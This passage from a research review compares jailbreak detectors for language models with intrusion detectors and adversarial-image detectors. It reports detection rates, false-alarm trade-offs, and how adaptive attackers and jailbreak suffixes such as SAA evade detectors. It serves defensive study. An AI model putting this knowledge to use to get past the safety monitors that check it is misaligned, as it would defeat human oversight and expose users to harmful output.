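*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared training with and without jailbreaks. The method changes how the language model processes a prompt so that the model itself refuses harmful ones. Because it isn't a separate detector, it has no suspicion score or adjustable threshold. It keeps the model's weights fixed, picks 20% of the model's attention heads (the components that combine information from different parts of the text), and learns to strengthen or weaken each one's output depending on the prompt.

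The training set has 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. Obidov and colleagues changed only the harmful ones between versions and tested each version on plainly harmful requests and eight kinds of jailbreak. The table gives averages over five language models. Over-refusal is how often the model refuses harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about how to shoot a goal in football.

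| Harmful prompts in training | Attacks rejected | Ordinary harmless prompts answered | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% |
| Plain requests only | 96.44% | 98.52% | 10.32% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.32% | 97.00% | 11.12% |
| GCG only | 97.18% | 97.96% | 11.44% |
| Five of each | 96.58% | 97.68% | 10.08% |

Training on plain requests worked about as well as training on the mixture. Plain requests are one of the nine kinds of attack in the test, but leaving them out of the test hardly changes the comparison (96.1% against 96.2%). The version trained on plain requests rejected more of the human-written jailbreaks, about 94% against 89%, although the mixture included five of them.

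Training only on human-written jailbreaks still gave the highest rejection rate, though the models then answered slightly fewer harmless prompts. Even the version trained on plain requests used some jailbreaks, because Obidov and colleagues tuned the method's settings on a validation set that included 20 of them.

### Separating framing from goal

FrameShield, a detector from Farzam's team, looks for jailbreaks that keep a harmful goal but change its framing. In the film script example, the goal is to learn how to cheat in an exam and the framing is the script. A network called ReDAct is trained to separate the two. It turns the language model's internal state into a goal vector and a framing vector. It trains on pairs of prompts that share either the goal or the framing but not both, and the loss encourages similar vectors for whichever one they share. Other parts of the loss discourage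 the goal and framing vectors from lining up and require them to contain enough information to rebuild the original state.

FrameShield then fits an anomaly detector to the framing vectors of about 1,200 harmless prompts. It rescales each vector to $z$, so that harmless prompts vary equally in every direction, and scores the part that the main directions of variation leave out:

$$s(x)=\lVert z-PP^\top z\rVert_2^2$$

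The matrix $P$ picks out the directions that accounted for 80% of the variance before rescaling. FrameShield thus looks for attacks in the directions where clean data vary least, as one half of the image detector HEAD does. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores for harmless prompts.

This last step needs only harmless prompts, but training ReDAct requires pairs of prompts known to share a goal or a framing. Farzam and colleagues built these pairs by asking GPT-4.1 to vary the goals and framings of existing prompts, including jailbreaks from PAIR, an attack that uses one language model to refine prompts against another. FrameShield therefore belongs with the detectors that train on jailbreaks, even though ReDAct's training objective doesn't require harm labels.

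One version of FrameShield uses the language model's last layer, and another uses the layer that best separates harmless from harmful calibration prompts. Across eight language models, the last-layer version averaged 73% accuracy and the chosen-layer version 81%, compared with 67% for JBShield. Knowing which calibration prompts were harmful therefore added about eight points, more than the last-layer version's six-point lead over JBShield. The test prompts came from the same collection ReDAct trained on, which probably favours FrameShield.

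The separation of framing from goal is also only partial. On Llama-3, differences in framing explained 22% of the variance in the framing vectors, and differences in goal explained 18%. FrameShield may therefore respond to harmful goals as well as to suspicious framings.

### Where the knowledge of harm comes from

Leaving out jailbreaks doesn't by itself explain why these methods work. MTK's feature requires malicious references, FrameShield improved with harmful calibration prompts, and JailDAM starts from a description of forbidden content. The AttentionSwitch experiment kept the method the same, and removing the jailbreaks made almost no difference. This is encouraging for defenders who have no jailbreak examples, but it isn't evidence that using them makes detection worse.

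The language model's own safety training is probably another source. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) found that safety-trained models' confidence in the first token of their answer differs between jailbreaks and harmless prompts. Their detector increases this difference by putting an instruction to answer affirmatively before the prompt. A likely reason for the difference is that a jailbreak splits the model's probability between the start of a refusal and the start of an answer. A model that had never learned to refuse would not show this split.

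AttentionSwitch relies on safety training even more directly, because its target answers for harmful prompts come from refusals the undefended model already produces. Fifteen requests could hardly teach a model what counts as harmful, but they may be enough to make it apply a distinction it has already learned. OpenChat-3.5, for instance, rejected 43% of the attacks without a defence and 93% after AttentionSwitch trained on plain requests alone.

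The developers of these language models may also have used jailbreaks in safety training. If so, a detector that reads the model's internal states benefits from jailbreak examples that the detector's developers never collected. Running the same detector on a model before and after safety training would measure this benefit. If it is large, the detector could miss the same attacks as the model, such as a fluent jailbreak on a topic that safety training neglected. A jailbreak full of gibberish would still look unusual as text.

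## What does intrusion detection show about new attacks and false alarms?

Network security researchers compared detectors trained with and without attack labels long before language models came under attack. In their tests, supervised detectors lose much or all of their advantage when the attacks are new, and detectors trained without attack labels sometimes do better. But the latter also raise many more false alarms. Because attacks make up a tiny share of traffic, false alarms are often the bigger problem, and jailbreak detectors have the same problem.

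An intrusion detection system monitors a network or a computer for break-ins. Signature systems look for patterns that experts have written down for known attacks. Anomaly systems learn what normal activity looks like and report deviations from it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) notes that signature systems such as Snort and Suricata are still common. These systems can't detect a "zero-day" attack, one that nobody has described yet. A classifier trained on labelled attacks may have the same weakness.

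### A comparison from 2005

In *Learning intrusion detection*, Laskov, Düssel and colleagues (2005) tested seven supervised and four unsupervised algorithms on the KDD Cup 1999 data, a set of network connection records from two evaluations run for DARPA, the US military's research agency. About 80% of the records are attacks, because every packet of some flooding attacks is recorded as a separate connection. Some of the most dangerous attacks hardly appear. The team therefore drew samples of 2,000 connections with 5% attacks and a more even mix of attack types.

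The supervised algorithms trained on 22 types of attack from the 1998 evaluation. One test used new examples of those types, and the other used 17 types from the 1999 evaluation that were not in the training data, including a worm and an attack on databases.

The best supervised algorithm on known attacks, a decision tree method called C4.5, caught 95% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. All seven supervised algorithms did much worse on unknown attacks, though a support vector machine did best by a clear margin. The unsupervised algorithms, which score a connection by its distance from its neighbours or from the centre of the data, did about equally well on both sets of attacks. They were roughly as accurate as the supervised algorithms were on unknown attacks.

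Laskov and colleagues conclude that unsupervised methods are the clear choice if a defender expects unknown attacks, because they don't require anyone to label data. But supervised detectors were just as accurate on unknown attacks and more accurate on known ones, so a defender who already has labels and faces both would still do better with a supervised detector.

The tie may even make the unsupervised algorithms look better than they are. They looked for outliers in unlabelled samples that included attacks, but the team used labelled validation data to choose settings such as the number of neighbours. They also seem to have worked directly on each test sample, whereas the supervised algorithms had to apply what they learned from the 1998 evaluation to the 1999 one. If normal traffic changed between the two, only the supervised algorithms would have done worse as a result. Resampling also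 couldn't make the traffic realistic, because DARPA's contractors had simulated it.

### Newer traffic

Later studies mostly agree that supervised detectors have trouble with new attacks. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and colleagues (*Which algorithm can detect unknown attacks?*, 2023) ran 47 algorithms on 11 datasets, removing each category of attack from the training data in turn. Supervised detectors tended to miss the removed attacks. Unsupervised detectors caught more of them but raised many false alarms and did clearly worse on known attacks. A combination of many unsupervised detectors did only slightly worse than supervised detectors on known attacks and better on unknown ones.

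*A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues, 2026) gives results for individual attacks. Its dataset, Lycos2017, contains about 1.8 million network flows (summaries of connections). Two attacks were left out of training: SQL injection, which hides database commands in a website's input, and Heartbleed, which exploits a flaw in encryption software to read a server's memory. The table shows how much benign traffic each detector flags when it catches 95% of an attack. DUAD and DAE-LR are autoencoders trained only on benign traffic.

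| Attack | Supervised neural network | DUAD | DAE-LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven known attacks, average | 0.1% | 25% | 21% |
| SQL injection, unseen | 0.6% | 22% | 34% |
| Heartbleed, unseen | 99% | 1.9% | 0.1% |

The supervised network had an AUROC of 0.996 on SQL injection, an attack it had not seen in training, perhaps because the training data included two other web attacks. On Heartbleed, the other unseen attack, it scored 0.07, so it nearly always rated the attack as safer than benign traffic. The autoencoders did far better on Heartbleed and far worse on SQL injection. The supervised network's average of 0.53 is close to chance, but with only two unseen attacks, it mainly reflects which ones the team happened to leave out of training.

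The figures for known attacks are probably too good. A single attack campaign can produce thousands of nearly identical flows, and a random split puts some of them in the training data and some in the test data. When Campos kept each campaign on one side of the split, or approximated this by keeping whole days together, supervised detectors scored lower. Wilkie and colleagues divided the flows of each known attack evenly between training and test data, so near-duplicates may have raised their supervised network's scores too.

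### An anomaly need not be an attack

In 2010, organisations seldom used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, despite many years of research. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, argue that this is because machine learning is better at finding activity similar to its training data than at finding something new. Unlike a spam filter, which trains on both spam and legitimate mail, an anomaly detector trains only on normal activity and has to treat everything else as anomalous. That works only if the training data covers nearly all normal behaviour, and network traffic is too varied for that.

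Unusual activity is often harmless. A new application or a large backup can look stranger than a careful break-in. Even when a detector correctly flags unusual activity, someone still has to work out whether it is an attack.

The first part of this argument also applies to supervised detectors, which need new attacks to resemble old ones. So it gives no reason to expect a classifier to find something like Heartbleed, while DAE-LR shows that a detector trained on benign traffic sometimes can. The second part is harder to answer, because a detector can't learn from benign data alone which unusual inputs are harmful.

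One response, which Sommer and Paxson recommend, is to give the detector a narrower task. Clean data can cover more of normal behaviour if that behaviour varies less. A narrower task also helped the jailbreak detector LCF. The problem remains for networks in general, though. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026), which presents an open-source detector for organisations with few resources, describes a persistent gap between academic prototypes and systems in use.

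### Why rare attacks make false alarms matter more

Suppose a detector checks a million inputs a day and 100 of them are attacks. If it catches 90% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 5%, it raises 90 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones. In general, if a share $q$ of inputs are attacks, the probability that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{q\,\mathrm{TPR}}{q\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-q)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

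The table applies this to three detectors, with $q=0.0001$.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 90 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 50 | about 1,000 | 5% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

The detector in the first row catches 40 more attacks than the one in the second, but it raises more than 1,200 extra false alarms for each additional attack it catches. If people have to investigate every alarm, the second detector is probably more useful, even though it misses half the attacks.

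Axelsson (2000) made this argument for a small office network in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He assumed a million log records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He thought research on power station and factory operators suggested that people lose faith in an alarm system when half its alarms are false, if not sooner.

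He then looked at published results. The anomaly detectors' false positive rates were at least ten times too high, though these results all came from one study. The best signature system in a DARPA evaluation came close to what he required, but the systems in that evaluation detected a much smaller share of the attacks that their designers hadn't known about.

In tests by Wilkie and colleagues, at 95% detection of known attacks, the supervised network would raise about 1,000 false alarms per million benign flows and DUAD about 250,000. For SQL injection, which neither had trained on, they would raise about 5,500 and 219,000. Heartbleed is the exception, because DAE-LR can catch it with fewer than 1,000 false alarms.

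A larger share of alarms are real where attacks are more common. If 1% of the inputs are attacks, about 15% of the alarms from the detector with 90% detection and 5% false positives are real. A chatbot might also refuse suspicious prompts automatically, so that nobody has to investigate them. False alarms then affect users instead of staff, and at a false positive rate of 5%, the chatbot refuses about one harmless prompt in 20.

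### How AUROC hides the problem

AUROC is the average detection rate over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%. Rates below 0.1% therefore make up only a thousandth of that average, though they may be the only ones a defender can tolerate. A detector that catches nothing at false positive rates below 1% and everything above that has an AUROC of 0.99. To catch any attacks among a million inputs, it would have to raise about 10,000 false alarms. AUROC also stays the same whether attacks are half of all inputs or one in 10,000.

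DUAD had almost the same AUROC on two known attacks: 0.909 on cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages, and 0.912 on an attack that ties up a server with slow requests. But when set to catch 95% of each attack, it flagged 92% of benign traffic for cross-site scripting and 18% for the slow requests.

Laskov and colleagues partly avoided this by measuring the area under the curve only up to a false positive rate of 10%. That range is still wide for a network with a million connections a day, where a 10% rate would mean 100,000 false alarms daily.

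### When normal use changes

A threshold set on clean data keeps its false positive rate only while normal use stays the same. Suppose the scores of harmless inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and their average later rises by half a standard deviation. A threshold set for 5% false positives now flags 12.6% of harmless inputs. One set for 0.1% flags 0.48%, nearly five times the intended rate. The absolute increase is smaller, but the relative increase is larger because strict thresholds depend on the extreme tail of the distribution.

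Many tests of intrusion detectors change the attacks but not the normal traffic, so they can't show whether false alarms rise when normal traffic changes. In the DARPA evaluation, false alarms didn't rise when the attacks were new, and Axelsson suspects this was because the background traffic hadn't changed. Such tests favour detectors whose definition of normal traffic is too narrow.

In *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Layeghy and Portmann (2022) trained four supervised detectors and three benign-only detectors on traffic from one network and tested them on traffic from three others. The average F1 score of the supervised detectors fell from 88% to 32%, and that of the benign-only detectors fell from 70% to 42%. Layeghy and Portmann conclude that the benign-only detectors generalise better.

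The evidence for that conclusion is weak because the two groups of detectors were tested on different mixes of traffic. The benign-only detectors were tested on equal numbers of attacks and benign flows, where flagging everything scores 67%, and they averaged 42%. The supervised detectors were tested on each dataset's original mix, and one dataset is 99.6% attacks. Flagging everything in that dataset scores 99.8%, the same score two of the supervised detectors got after training on it. The study does show that neither kind of detector transferred reliably.

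Some supervised detectors may have failed on new datasets because they relied almost entirely on one feature, such as the time-to-live value that limits how many steps a packet can take through a network. This feature separated attacks from benign traffic in one dataset but not in another. The prompt classifiers that recognised a dataset instead of an attack failed in much the same way.

Benign-only detectors can have this trouble between closely related datasets too. Campos cites an earlier study in which four unsupervised methods did well within each of two such datasets but got worse when moved from one to the other. His own supervised detectors also did poorly after that move. Developers can retrain on recent traffic, but if that traffic contains an unnoticed attack, the detector may learn to treat the attack as normal.

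### Jailbreak detectors at low false positive rates

Tehabsim and colleagues studied both problems in language models. They tested five detectors on four models and twelve kinds of jailbreak, with thresholds set for false positive rates of 5% and 1%. The attackers submitted published jailbreaks and did not try to evade the detectors.

Thresholds set on curated instructions produced far too many false positives on real users' prompts, as the section on overfitting described. The small number of calibration prompts wasn't the cause, because setting MTK's threshold on an equally small sample of real prompts gave a lower false positive rate. Thresholds set on one collection of real prompts also carried over better to another, though not perfectly.

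Correcting the threshold lowered detection rates. On Llama-2, MTK caught an average of 97% of the jailbreaks with the threshold set using curated instructions, but 57% with the threshold set using real prompts. Much of its apparent success had depended on a threshold that also flagged more than 20% of real users' harmless prompts.

The next table gives average detection rates with thresholds set on real prompts. The probe is a linear classifier trained on MTK's reference prompts, so neither it nor MTK had jailbreaks in its data. The only data the perplexity filter needs is a set of harmless prompts for setting its threshold.

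| Language model | MTK, 5% | MTK, 1% | Probe, 5% | Probe, 1% | Perplexity, 5% | Perplexity, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 57% | 13% | 71% | 36% | 25% | 17% |
| Llama-3 | 74% | 17% | 68% | 42% | 23% | 16% |
| Mistral | 61% | 16% | 51% | 29% | 21% | 12% |
| Vicuna | 55% | 37% | 40% | 19% | 12% | 9% |

On Llama-3 and Mistral, MTK catches more jailbreaks than the probe when the false positive rate is limited to 5%, but the probe catches more when the limit is 1%. MTK also has the higher AUROC on both models, so a developer who chose by AUROC would pick the detector that catches fewer jailbreaks under the stricter limit. The best result at the 1% limit is the probe's on Llama-3, where it catches 42% of jailbreaks with a measured false positive rate of 0.4%. Even at that rate, if 100 of a million prompts were jailbreaks, the probe would raise about 42 true alarms and 4,000 false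 ones.

Results differ sharply between jailbreaks, which the averages don't show. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.94 on the suffix jailbreak SAA. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, it caught none of these prompts. It caught 11% at a measured false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. The suffix seems to keep MTK from detecting the request. In a larger set of SAA prompts with 850 different requests, MTK also caught 11%, but it caught 94% of the same requests with the suffix removed.

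The perplexity filter had an average AUROC of only 0.57 on Llama-2, barely above chance. But with the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it caught every SAA prompt on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, while the probe caught none on any of the four models. A defender could run both to catch more kinds of jailbreak, though the filter would add false alarms of its own.

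## What changes when the attacker knows the detector?

An attacker who knows the detector and designs the attack to evade it can usually succeed, whether or not the detector was trained on attack examples. Training on attacks that adapt to the detector has brought the clearest improvement, but it works poorly against kinds of attack that weren't in the training.

Aldahdooh and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker with zero knowledge of the detector attacks only the model it protects, as in nearly all the tests so far. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the type of detector and its features, and one with perfect knowledge also knows the detector's architecture, training data and outputs.

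### Ten detectors, all evaded

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten image detectors, some trained on attacks and some not. An attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector could evade any of them. Five detectors made the attacker's task no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets.

Carlini and Wagner measured how much the attacker had to change an image to fool both the classifier and the detector. The table gives the average distance between the original and attacked images for four of the detectors on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

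| Detector | Trained on attacks? | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.05 |
| Classifier with an extra "adversarial" class | Yes | 2.26 |
| Separate neural network | Yes | 2.31 |
| Uncertainty with random neurons switched off | No | 3.68 |
| Kernel density estimate | No | 3.81 |

The two detectors that needed no attack examples did better here, but only one also worked on CIFAR-10. The density estimate failed there even when the attacker ignored it, because 80% of the attacked images had a higher density than their originals. The uncertainty detector forced the attacker to make changes five times as large as before, though people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner credit its randomness, which a supervised detector could also use. Blurring each image before classifying it, which also needs no attack examples, didn't hinder the attacker at all.

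The least effective detectors were neural networks trained to recognise attacks. They differed from the others in both design and training data, so this result isn't clear evidence against training on attacks.

Keeping the detector secret helped little. Attackers who knew only the type of detector and had similar training data evaded the detector with the extra class 98% of the time. Recent evaluations of language models also found that attackers who adapt to a defence often get past it, even if it stops most published attacks.

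### Training against an attacker who adapts

Metzen and colleagues found that detectors trained on one fixed attack could often detect another. They also tested an attacker who targeted the classifier and the detector together and could change each pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by only 1 step out of 255. Under this attack, the accuracy of a detector trained on fixed attacks fell close to chance, while the classifier's accuracy fell below 30%.

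They then trained another detector on attacks that they kept regenerating to evade its current version. Its accuracy stayed above 70% no matter how the attacker balanced the two targets. This is an argument for supervision, because a detector trained only on clean data has no attacks to learn from.

An accuracy of 70% still leaves many attacks undetected. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images and a false positive rate of 5%, the detector catches 45% of attacks. The test also used the same type of attack as the training. Carlini and Wagner later defeated Metzen's detector, but they tested only the version trained on fixed attacks.

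In *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) later trained a separate detector for each class against adaptive attacks and reported strong results. The researchers who re-examined this defense in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) initially believed that it would resist their attacks too. But the results call for caution, because a theorem discussed below shows that the figures Yin and colleagues published imply a level of robustness nobody had achieved in a classifier. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) continues this line of research.

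*Learning to Verify* reports the most recent of these tests. Its detector, called a verifier, is a second classifier trained to give attacked images their original labels. It flags an image if it assigns a low probability to the first classifier's answer. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel value changed by at most 8 steps out of 255, 57% of the attacks aimed at the verifier got past it. The figure was between 99% and 100% for three scores that need only clean images, including a simplified Mahalanobis distance, and 98% for a supervised detector, a logistic regression on the classifier's activations.

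Training on adaptive attacks accounts for the difference. When the researchers left these attacks out, the share of attacks that got past the verifier rose from 54% to 99.8% in a single comparison. Supervised training without adaptive attacks therefore did about as badly as no supervision.

The verifier did equally well against two other attack procedures with the same limit on each pixel. But it let through 96% of attacks that limited the total change to the image, and 95% on photographs of house numbers. The detector therefore still overfits, now to one type of perturbation. Only 38% of attacks got past it on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. The total limit was the same for all three datasets, so it may have allowed less change per pixel on the larger images.

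### Practising without real attacks

Developers who have only clean data can still train a detector against adaptive attackers by creating substitute attack examples. In *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025) argue that one-class detectors are easy to evade because they have never been trained on anomalies disguised as normal. Training on perturbed clean images alone doesn't solve this problem.

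Mirzaei and colleagues' method, COBRA, creates anomalies by severely distorting normal images, for example by cutting them up and rearranging the pieces. It distorts each image until a model of normal data no longer classifies it as normal. The detector then trains on adversarially perturbed versions of both the normal images and the anomalies. The researchers report a 26.1% improvement in AUROC under attack over earlier methods.

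This weakens the argument for supervision, since the training needs no real anomalies. But COBRA is designed to detect unusual content, such as a defective product, that an attacker has disguised. In adversarial example detection, the small perturbation is itself the anomaly, and severe distortions may be poor substitutes for it. Adversarial training alone is also not enough. *PatchGuard* (2025) applied it to several kinds of anomaly detector, including ones trained without anomalies, and found them still highly vulnerable.

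### Is clean data harder to imitate?

Leaving attacks out of training can make a detector harder to evade, which is a better argument for doing so than the claim that it prevents overfitting. An ordinary classifier has to label every possible input as clean or attacked, so an attacker can look for an input unlike anything in the training data that the classifier happens to label clean. A one-class detector draws a closed boundary around clean data and rejects everything outside it. According to *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017), tightening this boundary increasingly forces the attacker to imitate legitimate inputs, but is also likely to cause more false positives. Such imitation may be impossible for, say, a malicious PDF that must contain a working exploit.

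In *Improving the Security of Image Manipulation Detection*, Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi (2019) tested this idea on detectors of edited photographs. They combined a two-class classifier with two one-class classifiers, one for untouched images and one for edited images. A final one-class classifier, trained on untouched images, made the decision. An attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector tried to make edited images pass as untouched.

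| Type of editing | Mean squared change to evade the two-class classifier | Mean squared change to evade the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Median filter | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Contrast enhancement | 0.27 | 0.43 |

The attacker always succeeded, but had to change the images more to evade the combination. Even the largest figure, 0.60, corresponds to a typical change of less than one step out of 255 per pixel, which is too small to notice. Barni and colleagues didn't attack a one-class detector on its own, so the table can't show how much training on clean data alone protects against attack. The one-class detector for untouched images was also less accurate when there was no attack, especially on compressed images.

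The earlier example with two features helps explain why a closed boundary may not protect much. Suppose an attack works if it moves an input by 3 in any direction. The distance detector catches 77% of attacks in any fixed direction, but only 14% if the attacker moves each input towards the centre of the clean data. With 100 features, the detection rate for these inward attacks falls to almost zero, because most clean inputs lie far from the centre and moving them inwards makes them look more normal.

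The same thing seems to have happened to the simplified Mahalanobis detector in *Learning to Verify*. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.0055, so it scored the attacked image as less suspicious than the clean one in more than 99% of pairs. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of attacks on machine learning, notes that neither retraining on attacks nor rejecting outliers can stop attacks whose features match those of clean data, so the features have to be hard to manipulate.

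### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a result that applies to detectors trained with or without attack examples. A classifier and its detector count as robust on an image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if they accept $x$ and label it correctly, and either reject or correctly label every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If the pair is not robust on a share $\beta$ of images at distance $\epsilon$, one can construct a classifier that never rejects an image and fails on at most a share $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon/2$.

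The new classifier works as follows on a possibly attacked image $\hat{x}$:

1. If the original pair accepts $\hat{x}$, it gives the same label.
2. Otherwise, it searches for any image within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that the pair accepts, and gives that image's label.

To see why this works, suppose the pair is robust on the original image $x$, and the attacker moved it by at most $\epsilon/2$. The search can't come up empty, because $x$ itself is close enough and the pair accepts it. Whatever image $x'$ the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

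$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat{x})+d(\hat{x},x')\le\frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon$$

The pair must therefore label $x'$ correctly. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust at $\epsilon$. So if computing time doesn't matter, the option to reject images can at most double the perturbation size a system withstands.

That condition is the main caveat, because searching all the images around $\hat{x}$ is infeasible for a neural network. The construction therefore doesn't produce a usable classifier, and an efficient detector might still exist where no efficient classifier does. But the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. He therefore uses the theorem to check whether published results are plausible.

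For 12 of 14 published detectors, the reported results imply a classifier much more robust than any known at the time. They include four detectors described earlier:

| Detector | Dataset | Robust accuracy implied at half the distance | Best known classifier at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID, supervised | MNIST | 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis, supervised | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 59% |
| NIC, clean only | CIFAR-10 | 96% | 85% |
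| Feature squeezing, clean only | ImageNet | 67% | 54% |

Yin's detector is also on the list, with 90% against 66%. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the developers tested only fixed attacks, which are weak evidence about the worst case. The proof applies however the detector was trained, so resistance to informed attackers would be just as surprising in a detector trained on clean data as in a supervised one.

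The theorem also fits the design of the verifier in *Learning to Verify*, which resists some adaptive attacks by being a more robust classifier. The theorem doesn't apply directly to jailbreaks, because it requires a measure of distance between the original and the attacked input.

### What "attack-agnostic" can mean

Developers often call unsupervised detectors attack-agnostic, which is accurate in the sense that their training doesn't depend on any particular attack. This doesn't guarantee that they work against every attack, or against one designed to evade them.

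*Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025) describes a detector that trains small "student" networks to imitate a larger "teacher" on clean images, then scores each image by how much the networks' outputs differ. When the threshold was set for 10% false positives, an attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector succeeded about 20% of the time on photographs of house numbers. The same kind of attack almost always succeeded against LID, Mahalanobis and a third detector. But on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it usually succeeded against the student–teacher detector too.

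The result on house numbers is encouraging, but Rojas limited the attack to 20 steps with no restarts to save computing time, and a longer attack might do better. The attack also failed against every detector on MNIST, possibly because it was too weak there.

### What a fair comparison would need

None of these experiments isolates the effect of leaving attacks out of training when the attacker adapts. The comparison proposed earlier, which uses the same features for both detectors and sets their thresholds on clean data, would need a separate attack designed for each detector. Reusing attacks designed for the supervised detector would favour the one trained without attacks. In Barni's tests, the combination was never fooled by attacks aimed at the two-class classifier but was always fooled by attacks aimed at the combination itself.

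The attacks must also be strong enough. The uncertainty detector still caught 60% of the attacked images in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt, but a better attack succeeded 98% of the time. Testers should give both attacks the same computing budget and keep trying to improve them before concluding that either detector is robust.

Both detectors should also be trained against adaptive attackers, the supervised one on adaptive attacks and the other on stand-ins for attacks, made by adaptively perturbing clean data. Otherwise the test mostly measures the benefit of this training, as in *Learning to Verify*. The test attacks should include a type of perturbation that neither detector was trained on. The results should include detection rates at a fixed false positive rate and how much the attacker had to change each input, since two detectors that both fail may still differ in how hard they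 are to evade. Prompts have no natural measure of distance, so testers could instead limit and compare the number of attempts.

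## Can a detector learn from attack examples without overfitting to them?

It can, to a degree. Some methods learn from examples of anomalies but still treat anything far from clean data as suspicious. In some tests, they beat both detectors trained only on clean data and ordinary classifiers on kinds of anomaly that were missing from training. Most of this evidence comes from images of the wrong object, not from attacks, and the gains vary a lot between datasets. Against jailbreaks, developers have had more success updating the detector quickly whenever a new attack appears.

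### Training against stand-ins

Outlier exposure replaces attack examples with a broad collection of unrelated inputs. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, applied it to image classifiers as follows:

1. They trained a classifier on clean, labelled images in the usual way.
2. They took a large set of other photographs from the web and removed any that also appeared in the clean data.
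3. They continued the training on both sets, rewarding correct answers on clean images and uncertainty on the others.
4. They scored each new image by the classifier's confidence in its top class, with low confidence counting as suspicious.

If $f_c(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$ out of $k$ classes, the loss in the third step is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\left[-\ln f_y(x)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{stand-in}}\left[-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\ln f_c(x')\right]$$

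The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, it is 2.30 if every class gets 10%, and 4.15 if one class gets 91% and the others 1% each. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the classifiers on kinds of images that were in neither training set. With the threshold set to catch 95% of these anomalies, the false positive rate fell from 35% to 10% for CIFAR-10 and from 66% to 14% for Tiny ImageNet. A house-number classifier learned to flag emojis, although the stand-in anomalies it trained on were ordinary photographs.

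This probably works in part because very varied stand-ins resemble the evenly spread anomalies that a density threshold implicitly assumes. A classifier trained to distinguish normal data from these stand-ins can replace such a threshold without estimating a density.

In the earlier example with two features, suppose the stand-ins have the same centre as the clean inputs but three times the spread. At a distance $r$ from the centre, the likelihood ratio of stand-ins to clean inputs is proportional to $e^{4r^2/9}$, so the classifier flags the same inputs as the distance detector and catches 77% of each attack's inputs. When we add the 98 features that neither attack changes, the distance detector's rate drops to 16%, but a classifier still catches 77% if its stand-ins differ from clean inputs only in the original two features. Good stand-ins therefore reflect some knowledge about attacks,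 even if none of them is an attack.

A detector trained on poor stand-ins for attacks can learn the wrong difference. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy images as stand-ins, the classifier quickly memorised the noise and got no better at detecting anything else. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that training on stand-ins also works poorly when normal data are very diverse or anomalies are very subtle. Both limits matter for attack detection, because harmless prompts are diverse and adversarial perturbations are subtle. Training on unmodified photographs of trucks, for example, does little to help a detector recognise a slightly altered photograph of a dog. Plainly harmful requests may be better stand-ins for attacks that use prompts, since some detectors trained on them also caught jailbreaks.

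### A classifier that learned to look for blue

*Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024) compared outlier exposure with training on a narrow sample of real anomalies, using handwritten digits in seven colours. A digit counted as normal if it was red or a one, so a green seven was an anomaly. For outlier exposure, a classifier was trained on normal images and handwritten letters in the same seven colours. A second classifier was trained on normal images and only the blue anomalies.

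Across anomalies of all colours, the AUROC was 0.98 with the letters and 0.75 with the blue digits. About a sixth of the test anomalies were blue, so if the blue-digit classifier ranked those perfectly, its AUROC on the other colours averaged about 0.70.

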